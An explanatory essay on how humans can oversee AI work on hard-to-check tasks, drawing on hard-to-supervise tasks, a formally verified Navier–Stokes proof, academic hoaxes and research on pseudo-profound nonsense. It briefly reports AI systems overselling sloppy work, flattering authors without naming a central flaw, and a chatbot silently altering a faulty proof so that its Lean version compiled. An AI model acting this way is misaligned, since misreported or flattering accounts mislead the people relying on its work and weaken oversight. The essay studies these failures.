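# Overseeing AI Work in Fields Where Depth and Nonsense Are Hard to Tell Apart

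## What makes some work hard to check?

Human oversight of AI means that people examine what AI systems produce, such as chatbot answers, code and, increasingly, research, and decide whether it is good enough to use. The judge is whoever evaluates the work, either a person or another AI model acting on a person's behalf. Sometimes the judgment can be scored against a ground truth, which is an answer known independently of the judge's opinion. For example, by Wednesday everybody knows whether Tuesday's rain forecast was right. Nobody has such an answer when the judge must evaluate a philosophical argument or a plan for the next five years.

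The judge's verdict steers training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main form of training on human approval, people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the first model until its answers score higher. The verdict also affects what people rely on, for example which code an engineer adopts or which findings a company acts on. Even a developer who never trained on ratings would need them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that developers can improve an AI system by trial and error if they can tell whether it is doing a task as intended, but are stuck otherwise.

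All of this assumes that the judge can recognise good work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, gave an everyday example in an early talk on delegating open-ended questions. Someone who wears glasses asks whether to have laser eye surgery, and the experts who reply care only about the score the asker gives them. One says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because the surgery pays for itself over ten years. The two answers look equally good to the asker. Waiting for results doesn't help much with such questions, because outcomes can take ten years or more to arrive and still need interpreting. Checking the reasoning doesn't help much either, because the asker lacks the experts' knowledge. So the asker gives the higher score to whichever answer reads better, and training on such scores pushes a model towards answers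 that read well, whether or not they are right.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Many tasks don't have this problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. They take the spectrum from Jan Leike, who works on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Leike's 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* was about extending human feedback to harder tasks.

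A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a mathematical result is the standard example. A fuzzy task, such as saying what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether somebody has done it well. Bowkis and colleagues also count identifying objects in a picture as fuzzy. People cannot state the rule for what makes something a bus, yet they recognise buses perfectly well, so a lack of clear criteria does not by itself make a task hard to check. The same researchers treat writing as a fuzzy task that people can judge reliably, which is probably true of a cover letter but much less obviously true of an essay in metaphysics.

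Oversight becomes seriously difficult with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. Deciding which scientific hypotheses to believe has often been such a task. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without supporting evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

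Systematic errors in judgment are harder to correct than random ones. Averaging the verdicts of more judges reduces random error, but if the judges all lean the same way, it only adds confidence to the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that an expert can evaluate easily and a layperson cannot, so that the expert's verdict can serve as ground truth. In the cases that worry them most, no better expert is available. Work that looks well defined can also depend on fuzzy judgments. When an AI agent searches automatically for ways to make another model misbehave, the search may run smoothly, but somebody (or the agent) still chose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the transcripts.

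### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith considers what tools a judge has for evaluating work. In one kind of research, which he calls "number go up," good work improves a precise measure. His main example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text from the internet. Much of the work on making AI more capable is of this kind, as is some safety work, such as lowering the rate at which models cheat on tests.

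Ordinary empirical science is already harder to check. A biologist reading a colleague's paper has to judge whether the experiment was well run, what the results mean, whether they fit the other data, and what to try next, and no single number settles those questions. Scientists still have a strong record of answering them. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which repeatedly test ideas against data, and to mathematics and logic, which have let people check derivations fairly well even without computers. Fields that lack one of these tend to struggle. For example, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

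Conceptual research is work that neither tool helps much to check. The judge thinks about the work, argues about it with other people, and comes to a view without ever learning the answer. Philosophy is the obvious example, along with futurism and certain kinds of political debate. Such work can be hard to check even when a true answer exists. There is a truth about what the world will look like in 2040, but anyone who has to evaluate a forecast now will learn it too late.

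Carlsmith's term "conceptual research" describes how work can be evaluated, not how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it was not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A routine memo about a company's prospects in twenty years would qualify, even if little thought went into it. Work can also leave the category. Some worries about deceptive AI systems began as pure argument, but researchers could test them experimentally once models were capable enough.

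Conceptual research probably contains more than its share of hard-to-supervise tasks, but the two categories are not the same. Physicists misjudged the aether for a long time, even though their field had excellent tools for catching mistakes. Those tools eventually let them correct the error. Carlsmith grants that unaided argument carries some signal and that philosophy, ethics and politics have made progress. But he calls relying on human evaluation in those fields "dicey" because disagreement there is so widespread and persistent.

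### What would show the work to be wrong, and when?

Some very difficult work now falls at the clearly checkable end of the scale. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity (a "blow-up") in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that some 10,000 AI agents worked on it. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's own timings of about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean.

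Lean is a programming language in which a proof is written as code that compiles only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. So there is a definite way to show this result wrong, which is to find a step that doesn't follow, and the search for one took less than a day. That speed is new. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a rule of thumb from 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person forty hours. On the guess that a page of research takes twenty times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have needed 132,800 hours of human labour.

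However, a computer check in Lean verifies only the theorem, not the argument written for human readers, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the chatbot silently corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, so the code compiled even though the argument it was meant to verify was wrong.

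The problem with Navier–Stokes was milder. One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls the derivatives of one function using four further derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it proves less. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code therefore can't verify the written proof, which needs ordinary peer review, but they don't say the proof is wrong. They also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. None of this casts doubt on the theorem, but somebody still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the question people were asking, and a compiler can't determine whether the result matters.

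A philosopher might argue that the welfare of people born in a thousand years counts as much as that of people alive today. Lean could in principle confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true, which is what most of the dispute is about. A critic might find a word that changes its meaning partway through the argument, or a case in which the principle has an intolerable result. But a defender can accept that result and keep the principle. A refutation might be found quickly or never, and competent people may go on disagreeing about whether it succeeds.

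A five-year strategy can be tested by waiting five years, but the decision to adopt it has to be made at the start, and the result is only one data point. That result also depends on luck and market conditions, so it may not show whether the plan was sound, and nobody sees how the rejected plan would have done. Carlsmith notes that whether a business strategy made money is a good measure for training AI, but that each measurement takes years and there are few of them to learn from.

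Researchers can test a new theory by looking for observations that contradict its predictions, if it makes any they can measure. This could take a month if the instruments exist or decades if they don't, and a theory that predicts nothing measurable can last indefinitely. Mathematicians can meanwhile check whether the theory is internally consistent, which is a well-defined question, but a consistent theory may still fail to describe our universe.

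### Agreement, approval and correctness

People who discuss the quality of AI work often conflate three things: whether experts agree about it, whether they approve of it, and whether it is correct. This does no harm on tasks with clear right answers. Mathematicians agree about a proof and approve of it because it is correct, and if they make a mistake, someone can point to the faulty line. The habit of treating one of the three as evidence for the others comes from cases like that, and it works poorly where correctness is harder to check.

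Experts can agree and still be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. They can also approve of work without agreeing on its conclusions, which is common in philosophy. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers have a reasonable amount of consensus about which work is good, what counts as a novel argument and which objections have force, but much less about the answers to the big questions. A philosopher can admire two papers that contradict each other, though at most one of them has the right conclusion. Experts sometimes reject correct work too, and Bowkis and colleagues note that whole fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas.

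The gap between approval and correctness matters most for overseeing AI because ratings record approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks. The gap already appears in practice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell sloppy or incomplete work, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. High agreement among raters would not close the gap, because raters with the same blind spot will make the same mistake.

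### How fields get rid of bad ideas

Bowkis and colleagues use iteration to explain why physics works even though judges are so fallible. Physicists proposed many hypotheses, built on them, found that some were false, and revised. This works well where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in fields such as psychology, where firm verification is difficult. Bowkis and colleagues add that the credibility of a whole field can fall as well as rise.

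In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that people can judge an idea by new evidence from outside, or by their own sense of whether it is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. He thinks people differ enormously in how good that sense is. In a science like biology, people with good judgment work out the truth early from hints, then keep collecting more direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Byrnes's example is plate tectonics, where a sceptic unmoved by seven independent lines of evidence can expect an eighth from the mid-Atlantic ridge. Philosophers have no comparable evidence to collect. On Byrnes's account, bad ideas in philosophy therefore survive, and it never becomes common knowledge who the bad philosophers are, so they rise through the ranks and hire others like themselves.

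Byrnes offered this as a first approximation, without data, and it is probably too harsh on philosophy. The shared sense of quality that Carlsmith reports is some evidence against it, but perhaps not much, because a profession that had selected its members badly for decades might also agree about what good work looks like.

John Wentworth, another researcher in the discussion, thought Carlsmith had made ordinary science look too safe. Wentworth had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals after releasing them, and found one figure of about one millisecond and another of about ten. Repeating the experiments would not resolve the difference, because both measurements are repeatable. According to Wentworth, one of them rested on an unstated and false assumption about what was being measured. Noticing this takes conceptual judgment that no experiment supplies,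 and a scientist who refused to make such judgments would conclude that biology is messy and move on.

Carlsmith replied that his category concerns how people evaluate a claim, regardless of the thinking that produced it. Once somebody suggests that the chemical leaves the gap between cells sooner than the cells reabsorb it, biologists can presumably test the suggestion. Wentworth then raised an objection that is harder to answer. If an AI reviewer names a key idea that a paper is missing, a researcher can usually verify that, but the researcher has no way to verify a claim that nothing is missing. Wentworth had already run into this problem with language models that praised a piece of his work without mentioning its central confusion.

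Carlsmith answered that other fields share this difficulty with safety research. Anyone who wants AI systems to do good biology will face it too, and will have a financial incentive to solve it. That is a fair reason for optimism about ordinary science, but Carlsmith did not extend it to the work that most resembles philosophy and futurism. He thinks such work is even harder to evaluate and that humans have a worse record at it.

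## What do academic hoaxes show about expert judgment?

A hoax is one way to get a ground truth in a field that lacks one. Somebody sends a journal a paper they believe is worthless and waits to see whether the editors or reviewers notice. Unlike with an ordinary philosophy paper, the author knows the right verdict in advance, or thinks so. Five well-known cases, one of which was probably not a hoax, support a weaker conclusion than the one commentators often draw, that the experts in some field can't tell depth from nonsense. The papers got through for different reasons, and sometimes nobody qualified had read them.

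### An article about physics that no physicist read

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, arguing that quantum gravity, a still-speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, has progressive political implications. He presented a New Age idea called the "morphogenetic field" as a leading theory of quantum gravity. He also compared the axiom of equality in set theory, which says only that two sets with the same members are identical, to equality in feminist politics. All his citations were real. That May, Sokal revealed in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that the article was a parody, written so that any physics undergraduate would see the joke. He had wanted to know whether the editors would print nonsense if it sounded good and flattered their politics.

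But no such undergraduate saw the article before publication. *Social Text* did not use peer review, in which outside specialists assess a paper. *Belittled Magazine*, a later memoir by Robbins, one of the editors, describes the journal as a little magazine that began as a publication of the left. The editors read the article themselves, for a special issue on disputes about science, and didn't much like it. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the footnotes, and he refused. They printed it anyway because they took it for a professional scientist's earnest attempt to find support in postmodern philosophy.

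The editors lacked the expertise to judge the physics and deferred to an author who seemed to have it. The sociologist Steve Fuller, who had written for the same issue, was fooled for a different reason. In a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), he admitted that he had missed the ruse and had blamed the article's oddities on the author's physics education, which he assumed had left out the history of the subject. A charitable reader can explain away many flaws this way.

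Andrew Ross, another of the editors, argued in Times Higher Education that any publication can fall for a well-crafted hoax and that open-minded publishing depends on authors' good faith. The literary theorist Stanley Fish similarly argued that scholars have to trust their colleagues' reports. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel replied to Fish in Lingua Franca that referees have to trust experimental reports because they usually can't verify them. But Sokal had made an argument, they wrote, and its cogency was "fully open to view."

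That seems right but incomplete, and it will matter for later hoaxes. Only someone who can follow an argument can judge it, and the editors couldn't follow the mathematics. Sokal's better complaint is that even a reader with no physics could have noticed that the article jumps from quotations to conclusions without any reasoning. He was also fairly modest about the result, calling the experiment "admittedly uncontrolled" from the start and later writing that publication of the parody showed only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty.

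### Physicists reading physics

A physicist would probably have caught Sokal's article. Physicists have nevertheless passed comparable work in their own field.

Igor and Grichka Bogdanov were twin brothers who presented popular science programmes on French television. The University of Burgundy gave Grichka a doctorate in mathematics in 1999. Igor failed his first defence, but his advisers agreed that he could have the degree if he published three peer-reviewed articles. He did, and received a doctorate in theoretical physics in 2002. In 2001 and 2002 the brothers published five papers about the first moments of the universe, some in respected journals such as *Annals of Physics* and *Classical and Quantum Gravity*.

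Unlike Sokal's article, these papers went to specialists. One referee for *Classical and Quantum Gravity* called the work "sound, original, and of interest." Roman Jackiw, a physicist at MIT who approved Igor's thesis, said it contained many points he did not understand, but the ideas could possibly make sense. He said it showed "some originality and some familiarity with the jargon," which was all he asked for. Ignatios Antoniadis, who had approved Grichka's thesis, later said he had given it a "rapid and indulgent reading" and had been completely mistaken. The supervisor who had taken over the brothers' work vouched only for the parts of Grichka's thesis within his own specialty.

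The affair became public in October 2002, when the physicist Max Niedermaier suggested in an email that the theses and papers were a spoof like Sokal's. The email spread, and the mathematical physicist John Baez opened a discussion of it online. Niedermaier then apologised because he had not read the papers, and the brothers insisted they were sincere. Most of the physicists who joined the discussion thought the work was badly flawed. An internal report by the French national research centre later concluded that the theses had no scientific value.

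Baez's treatment of one sentence shows how much effort it can take to establish that a statement is empty. The brothers had written that the plane in which Foucault's pendulum swings is always aligned with the initial singularity, the starting point of the universe. Baez asked them what this meant, and from their answer he concluded that, since the big bang happened everywhere, the plane of any pendulum can be said to intersect it. This means only that the plane contains some point, which is true of every plane. The sentence had sounded like a discovery about the origin of inertia. To show that it was trivial, Baez had to know the vocabulary and question the brothers until they said something definite.

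Theoretical physics has better tools than cultural studies for telling depth from nonsense, and critics eventually used them to ask the Bogdanov brothers precise mathematical questions that they failed to answer. But the tools only help if somebody uses them, as Eli Hawkins did when he refereed one of the brothers' papers. He went through it in detail and recommended rejection because in one section "almost nothing is right." A different journal, *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, published another of their papers. Its editorial board later agreed that this was a mistake, though the journal never formally withdrew the paper.

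### Papers that perhaps nobody read

Some hoaxes in computer science have used much cruder nonsense. In 2005 three graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates fake research papers with graphs and citations. It writes the text using a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building sentences by filling slots with words and phrases. The students sent one of the papers, *Rooter*, to a large conference they suspected of accepting almost anything. The organisers accepted it and invited them to speak. None of the three assigned reviewers had returned an opinion, so the acceptance doesn't show whether a computer scientist can recognise gibberish. The conference withdrew the invitation after the students described the hoax on their website.

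Some later SCIgen papers did receive reviewers' comments. In 2008 a conference in Wuhan, co-sponsored by the engineering association IEEE, accepted one from a fictitious "Herbert Schlangemann" and invited him to chair a session. The official review described the paper's results in the same meaningless jargon and advised the authors to develop their ideas "more cogently." It is hard to believe that anyone had thought about the contents.

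Academics also used SCIgen in earnest, to pad their publication lists. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé found at least 85 SCIgen papers in IEEE and Springer publications, and the two publishers withdrew more than 120. In 2021 Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac reported 243 in the academic literature, or about 75 per million papers in information science. That is one of the few figures here that resembles a frequency, but it covers only published text from a single generator that leaves recognisable traces. It wouldn't include fluent modern AI writing, such as the work attributed to the invented philosopher Jianwei Xun.

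John Bohannon came closer to testing reviewers' competence in a 2013 article for *Science*. He wrote a dull but credible paper with errors that any competent reviewer should have found, and sent slightly different versions of it to 304 open-access publishers, whose articles are free to read. About 52% of them (157) accepted it. As the blog post *Stones glass houses etc* (2013) points out, the paper claimed that a molecule slowed the growth of cells, but the untreated cells used for comparison had not received the same alcohol-containing solution, and alcohol itself kills cells. The paper also claimed, based on a second experiment, that the molecule interacted with radiation, but the cells used for comparison had received no radiation.

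This gives Bohannon the firmest ground truth of the five cases. Readers don't need to share his taste or politics to see that those experiments can't support their conclusions. The blog post calls the sting "exactly the same thing" as Sokal's, which doesn't seem quite right, because a reviewer of Bohannon's paper needed only ordinary training in biology. But we can't tell from an acceptance whether a reviewer missed the error or no reviewer looked. Bohannon also sent nothing to subscription journals, so the 52% acceptance rate can't show that open-access publishers are worse. The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz (2020) cites the sting for a narrower point, that anyone willing to pay can find a scholarly-looking publisher for any text.

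### The grievance studies project

In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian carried out the largest hoax aimed at particular academic fields. They wrote 20 papers for journals in gender studies, fat studies and related subjects. They called these fields "grievance studies" and thought they put politics ahead of truth. Their account, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship*, appeared in the magazine Areo in 2018. When the project ended, journals had accepted seven papers and published four of those. The hoaxers had given up on six, and seven were still undecided.

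The best-known paper reported observations of dogs and their owners in the parks of Portland, Oregon, and used them to discuss rape culture. Its fictitious author claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours watching and to have inspected the genitals of just under 10,000 dogs. One reviewer called the paper "incredibly innovative," and the journal, *Gender, Place and Culture*, chose it for a series marking its 25th anniversary. The paper also ended the project. A Twitter account that mocks poor scholarship drew attention to it in the summer of 2018, reporters could find no trace of the author, and the journal asked for proof of identity. The hoaxers confessed to the *Wall Street Journal* in August and went public in October.

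The hoaxers' first, cruder papers failed. A gender studies journal rejected an earlier paper by Lindsay and Boghossian about the penis as a "social construct," which then appeared only in a weak journal that charged authors a fee. The hoaxers concede in Areo that they had been wrong to think any highly regarded gender studies journal would publish anything like it. So they studied the literature, followed the reviewers' advice, and got better at writing hoaxes.

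The hoaxers put their correspondence with the journals online, so Lagerspetz could reconstruct what happened. He counts 19 manuscripts, which were submitted 28 times and received 21 final decisions, including seven acceptances. The hoaxers say that 80% of their papers reached full peer review, but by his count only 11 manuscripts did, and editors rejected the rest at once. Six of the acceptances followed peer review. The seventh came from a poetry therapy journal, which accepted a piece of literary writing without review. The journals that accepted papers had an average impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles, of 0.89, compared with 1.58 for those that rejected them.

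Of the six reviewed papers that journals accepted, three were theoretical and three claimed to report data. Lagerspetz found that invented data gave the best chance of acceptance, and the hoaxers' own list of papers fits this. Five of the twenty papers on it stand out for their use of supposed data. By the end, journals had accepted three of these five and the hoaxers had abandoned none. Of the other fifteen, journals had accepted four and the hoaxers had abandoned six. These numbers are small, but the reason for the pattern is clear. Reviewers of the dog park paper asked for more detail about how the observations were collected. The hoaxers made up the detail, and the next version was more convincing. Boghossian and Nagel had made this exception for experimental reports in 1996, and the journalist Daniel Engber argued that the same trick would work in almost any empirical discipline.

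The two sides describe the reviews very differently. The hoaxers write that reviewers often pushed them to be more politically biased. They can point to some odd requests, such as one to remove the phrase "final frontier" because it implied colonial conquest. Lagerspetz counts 37 reviews, which average just over 1,000 words and contain 97 suggestions for further reading in total. Some of the advice was sensible. A reviewer of a paper on pornography told the authors to drop their statistics, because quantitative analysis of four people makes no sense. David Schieber, who had reviewed a paper that a sociology journal rejected, complained that the hoaxers had quoted selectively from his review, which he had meant to help the authors.

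In the abstract of *"The Grievance Studies Affair" Project* (2020), Lagerspetz concludes that the boundary between a hoax and a seriously written paper "gradually became blurred." On his reading, the project mostly tested how quickly three educated outsiders could learn to write acceptable papers in a neighbouring field. That is a fair point, but it doesn't fully excuse the journals. Trust in data can't explain why they accepted the three theoretical papers, whose arguments were as open to inspection as Sokal's. Whether reviewers should have rejected those papers depends on how bad they were.

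### Were the papers as bad as the hoaxers said?

In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, the psychologist Geoff Cole (2023) found the hoax papers much milder than the descriptions that made them famous. The dog park paper explicitly calls its comparison between training men and training dogs metaphorical, although it was said to recommend training men like dogs. Another paper, which no journal had accepted, suggests inviting white students to sit on the floor or wear light chains as a voluntary exercise, although it was said to propose chaining them to the floor.

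One of the accepted theoretical papers was supposedly a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with feminist terms substituted. Cole ran the paper through two plagiarism checkers, which put the similarity at 0.2% and zero. He found a few shared ideas, such as rejecting half-measures, but these are common in political manifestos. The paper left out the hateful parts of the original, so the reviewers who accepted it weren't approving those. Cole suspects that the hoaxers misremembered their own work while rushing to prepare the announcement, though he admits this is speculation.

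Cole (2021) had earlier objected that the hoaxers never tested whether their ideas were absurd. This matters more than the missing hatred, because the method depends on knowing that the papers deserved rejection, and an author's insincerity doesn't establish that. Sokal had argued that editors should judge an article's ideas regardless of whether the author believes them. If he was right, a paper written as a joke might still contain a decent argument, especially after several rounds of advice from specialists.

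In their reply to Cole, *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated* (2021), the hoaxers defend their methods but accept that the project should not be understood as hoaxes and that *Fat Studies* should reinstate the article it had retracted. If the article deserves to be in the journal, it is hard to say the reviewers were wrong to accept it. The hoaxers could have avoided some of this difficulty by asking independent readers to rate the papers before submitting them, although in a field where quality is hard to judge, those readers might have disagreed too.

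### The missing control group

Suppose all the papers were worthless. Seven of the 20 were accepted, but the significance of that 35% rate depends on how often the same journals accept sincere papers. The two rates can be compared with a likelihood ratio, the acceptance rate for sincere papers divided by the rate for hoaxes. If the ratio is 1, acceptance gives no information about whether a paper is sincere or a hoax. The three journals in this table are imaginary.

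| Journal | Accepts sincere papers | Accepts hoaxes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 1.14 |
| B | 10% | 35% | 0.29 |
| C | 40% | 2% | 20 |

Suppose each journal receives 900 sincere papers and 100 hoaxes. Journal A accepts 360 sincere papers and 35 hoaxes, so hoaxes make up about 9% of what it publishes, and its reviewers have barely reduced their share from the original 10%. Journal B accepts 90 sincere papers and 35 hoaxes, which raises the share of hoaxes to 28%. Acceptance at journal B is evidence that a paper is fake, because a hoax is 3.5 times as likely to be accepted as a sincere paper. At journal C, the share of hoaxes falls to about half a percent.

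Journals A and B would look identical in a hoaxer's report. The ratio depends on discrimination, which is how well a judge separates good work from empty work. A raw acceptance rate reflects both discrimination and response bias, a judge's general tendency to say yes or no. A lenient journal will accept more hoaxes than a strict one even if their reviewers are equally perceptive.

None of the five cases included an acceptance rate for sincere papers at the same journals. Even the rate for hoaxes is uncertain. Leaving out undecided papers, the grievance studies project succeeded with 7 of 13, or 54%. Lagerspetz's count of final decisions gives 7 of 21, or 33%, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 17% to 55%. Lindsay once mentioned 48 submissions in total, apparently including early attempts that the project's website leaves out, and 7 of 48 is 15%. The hoaxers expected at least 10 of the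 20 papers to succeed eventually. Authors routinely try another journal after a rejection, so the success rate per paper differs from the rate per submission, and each needs its own comparison with sincere work.

A fair control group would also need to match the hoaxes for effort. According to Cole, the three hoaxers together spent around 155 hours a week on the project, with no data to collect. Papers polished full-time and tailored to reviewers' tastes might well do better than the average honest submission, so something like journal B is less far-fetched than it looks.

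The political scientist Yascha Mounk answered this criticism by saying that the hoaxers had never promised a statistical study and had shown what they set out to show, that such papers could get published. The hoaxers themselves write in Areo that the study was not "particularly controlled" and that most scholarship is sound. But they also write that their data reveal a serious problem in these fields, and that claim needs a comparison. Mounk observed that sociology journals had rejected every paper they received. Those rejections are suggestive, but they can't serve as a control because the sociology journals didn't receive the same papers as the others.

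Some much earlier studies were better designed. *Publication Prejudices*, an experiment on peer review, had 75 reviewers judge manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. Reviewers agreed poorly with one another and were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views. Since the procedures were identical, their quality can't explain this bias. In a study published in 1990, William Epstein sent fictitious articles to social work journals. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner considered this study much more systematic than Sokal's hoax, yet it attracted little attention. Hilgartner suggested that audiences demand less evidence when they already view the target unfavourably.

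Hoaxes show that worthless work can get past the people responsible for stopping it, including specialists with time to read it, in physics as well as cultural studies. One clear case is enough to show this, but hoaxes can't show how often it happens or whether reviewers in one field are worse at noticing than reviewers in another. Finding that out would require giving the same judges both sincere and empty work, without telling them which was which, and counting how often they mistook either kind for the other.

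## Why does empty writing strike readers as deep?

Some psychologists have come closer to the comparison that the hoaxes lacked by asking the same readers how deep they find meaningful statements and empty ones. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) built up to this design over four studies in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*. They use "pseudo-profound bullshit" to mean statements that sound deep but have no discernible meaning. They borrowed "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk that aims to impress, without much concern for the truth.

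### Random sentences

The empty statements came from two websites that assemble them at random. One recombines words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the bestselling author of *Quantum Healing*. The other uses a list of profound-sounding words compiled by its creator. Typical results are "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and "Imagination is inside exponential space time events." Pennycook and colleagues compare "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" with the same six words in a jumbled order, which would not seem profound. Readers take correct grammar as a sign that somebody was trying to say something, so they look for a meaning.

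Participants rated each statement from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "not at all profound," 2 "somewhat," 3 "fairly," 4 "definitely" and 5 "very profound." They also took tests of reflective thinking. Each problem in these tests has a tempting wrong answer, so people who check their first thought do better.

| Study | Participants | Average for empty statements | Average for other statements | Correlation of empty-statement ratings with reflective thinking |
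|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 students | 2.6 | none | −0.33 and −0.28 (two tests) |
| 2 | 187 online workers | 2.46 | Chopra's tweets 2.77 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 114 online workers | 2.72 | motivational quotations 3.05, mundane statements 1.44 | −0.33 |
| 4 | about 230 online workers | 2.29 | motivational quotations 3.13 | −0.21 |

The correlations in studies 2 and 3, and the 2.72 in study 3, are based on both Chopra's tweets and the random sentences. The paper gives slightly inconsistent figures for the size of the last sample.

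In every study, people on average rated the nonsense below the midpoint of the scale, so it seems a bit strong for Pennycook and colleagues to conclude from the first study that participants "largely failed to detect that the statements are bullshit." Only 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3. Most of the rest averaged between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and the scale had no option for "this means nothing." The instructions also said that the statements came from "relevant websites" and asked participants to think about what each one might mean. Someone who did so and answered "somewhat profound" may just be giving the experimenter the benefit of the doubt. The researchers admit that people may assume any statement in a psychology study is meant to convey something.

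The differences between people are more informative than the averages. People who did well on the reflective thinking tests rated the nonsense lower in all four studies. People with larger vocabularies, measured by a 12-item test of word meanings, also rated it lower, with correlations of −0.37 in the first study and −0.30 in the second. These relationships are moderate. A correlation of −0.33 means that one score accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other, so many careful reasoners could still have been impressed. In study 2, people who solved the reasoning problems were reliably harder to impress, but people who described themselves as enjoying careful thought were not (the correlation was −0.13, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample).

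Random generation is better evidence that a statement is empty than a hoaxer's low opinion of their own paper, because nobody meant anything by the sentence. But a reader might still find a sensible meaning in it. Several readers raised this objection in comments on *New frontiers in bullshitology* (2015), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. One noted that a remark by the philosopher J. L. Austin, "Sentences are not as such either true or false," might look just as vacuous to someone who hadn't read Austin. Another took the sentence about wholeness for the claim of an idealist philosopher, which would make it false, not meaningless. A third, who had read a lot of Chopra, could translate the tweet "Attention and intention are the mechanics of manifestation" as saying that to get what you want, you have to want it strongly enough and keep your mind on it, which is probably bad advice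 but not empty.

The objection is more serious for the tweets than for the random sentences. Still, participants' ratings of the two correlated at 0.88, so whatever makes people receptive to one seems to make them receptive to the other. The meaningful quotations have their own problems. One was "A wet person does not fear the rain," and a commenter from Vancouver replied that a wet person in cold mountains should fear it.

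### A lower threshold or better discernment

Pennycook and colleagues suggest two reasons why someone might rate nonsense highly. The first is a general tendency to find statements profound, whatever their content. According to a theory of Spinoza's that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived, people have to accept a statement to understand it and can reject it only with further effort. Some people may rarely make that effort. The second is that the reader fails to notice that a particular statement is empty and mistakes its vagueness for depth.

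These are the response bias and discrimination of the previous section, and signal detection theory provides a way to measure them separately. Suppose that each statement gives a reader an impression of depth. The impression is stronger on average for meaningful statements, but it varies, following a bell curve of the same width for both kinds. The reader calls a statement profound if the impression exceeds a certain threshold. Let H be the proportion of meaningful statements that the reader calls profound, and F the proportion of empty ones. Then

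d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(30%) is about −0.52. The first quantity, d′ ("d prime"), measures discrimination. It is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, in standard deviations, and it is zero for a reader who can't tell the two kinds apart. The second, c, measures response bias. A negative c means a generous reader and a positive c a strict one.

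| Readers | Meaningful statements called profound (H) | Empty statements called profound (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Sceptical | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| Discerning | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

The sceptics accept less nonsense than the generous readers, but they also dismiss 50% of the meaningful statements instead of 30%. If a test contains equal numbers of each kind, both groups classify 60% correctly, so the sceptics are stricter but no better at telling the two kinds apart. A hoaxer who sent both groups only nonsense would see the sceptics accept 30% of it and the generous readers 50%, and would wrongly conclude that the sceptics were much better judges. Telling readers to be on their guard might well make them stricter in the same way, and this could be mistaken for better judgement.

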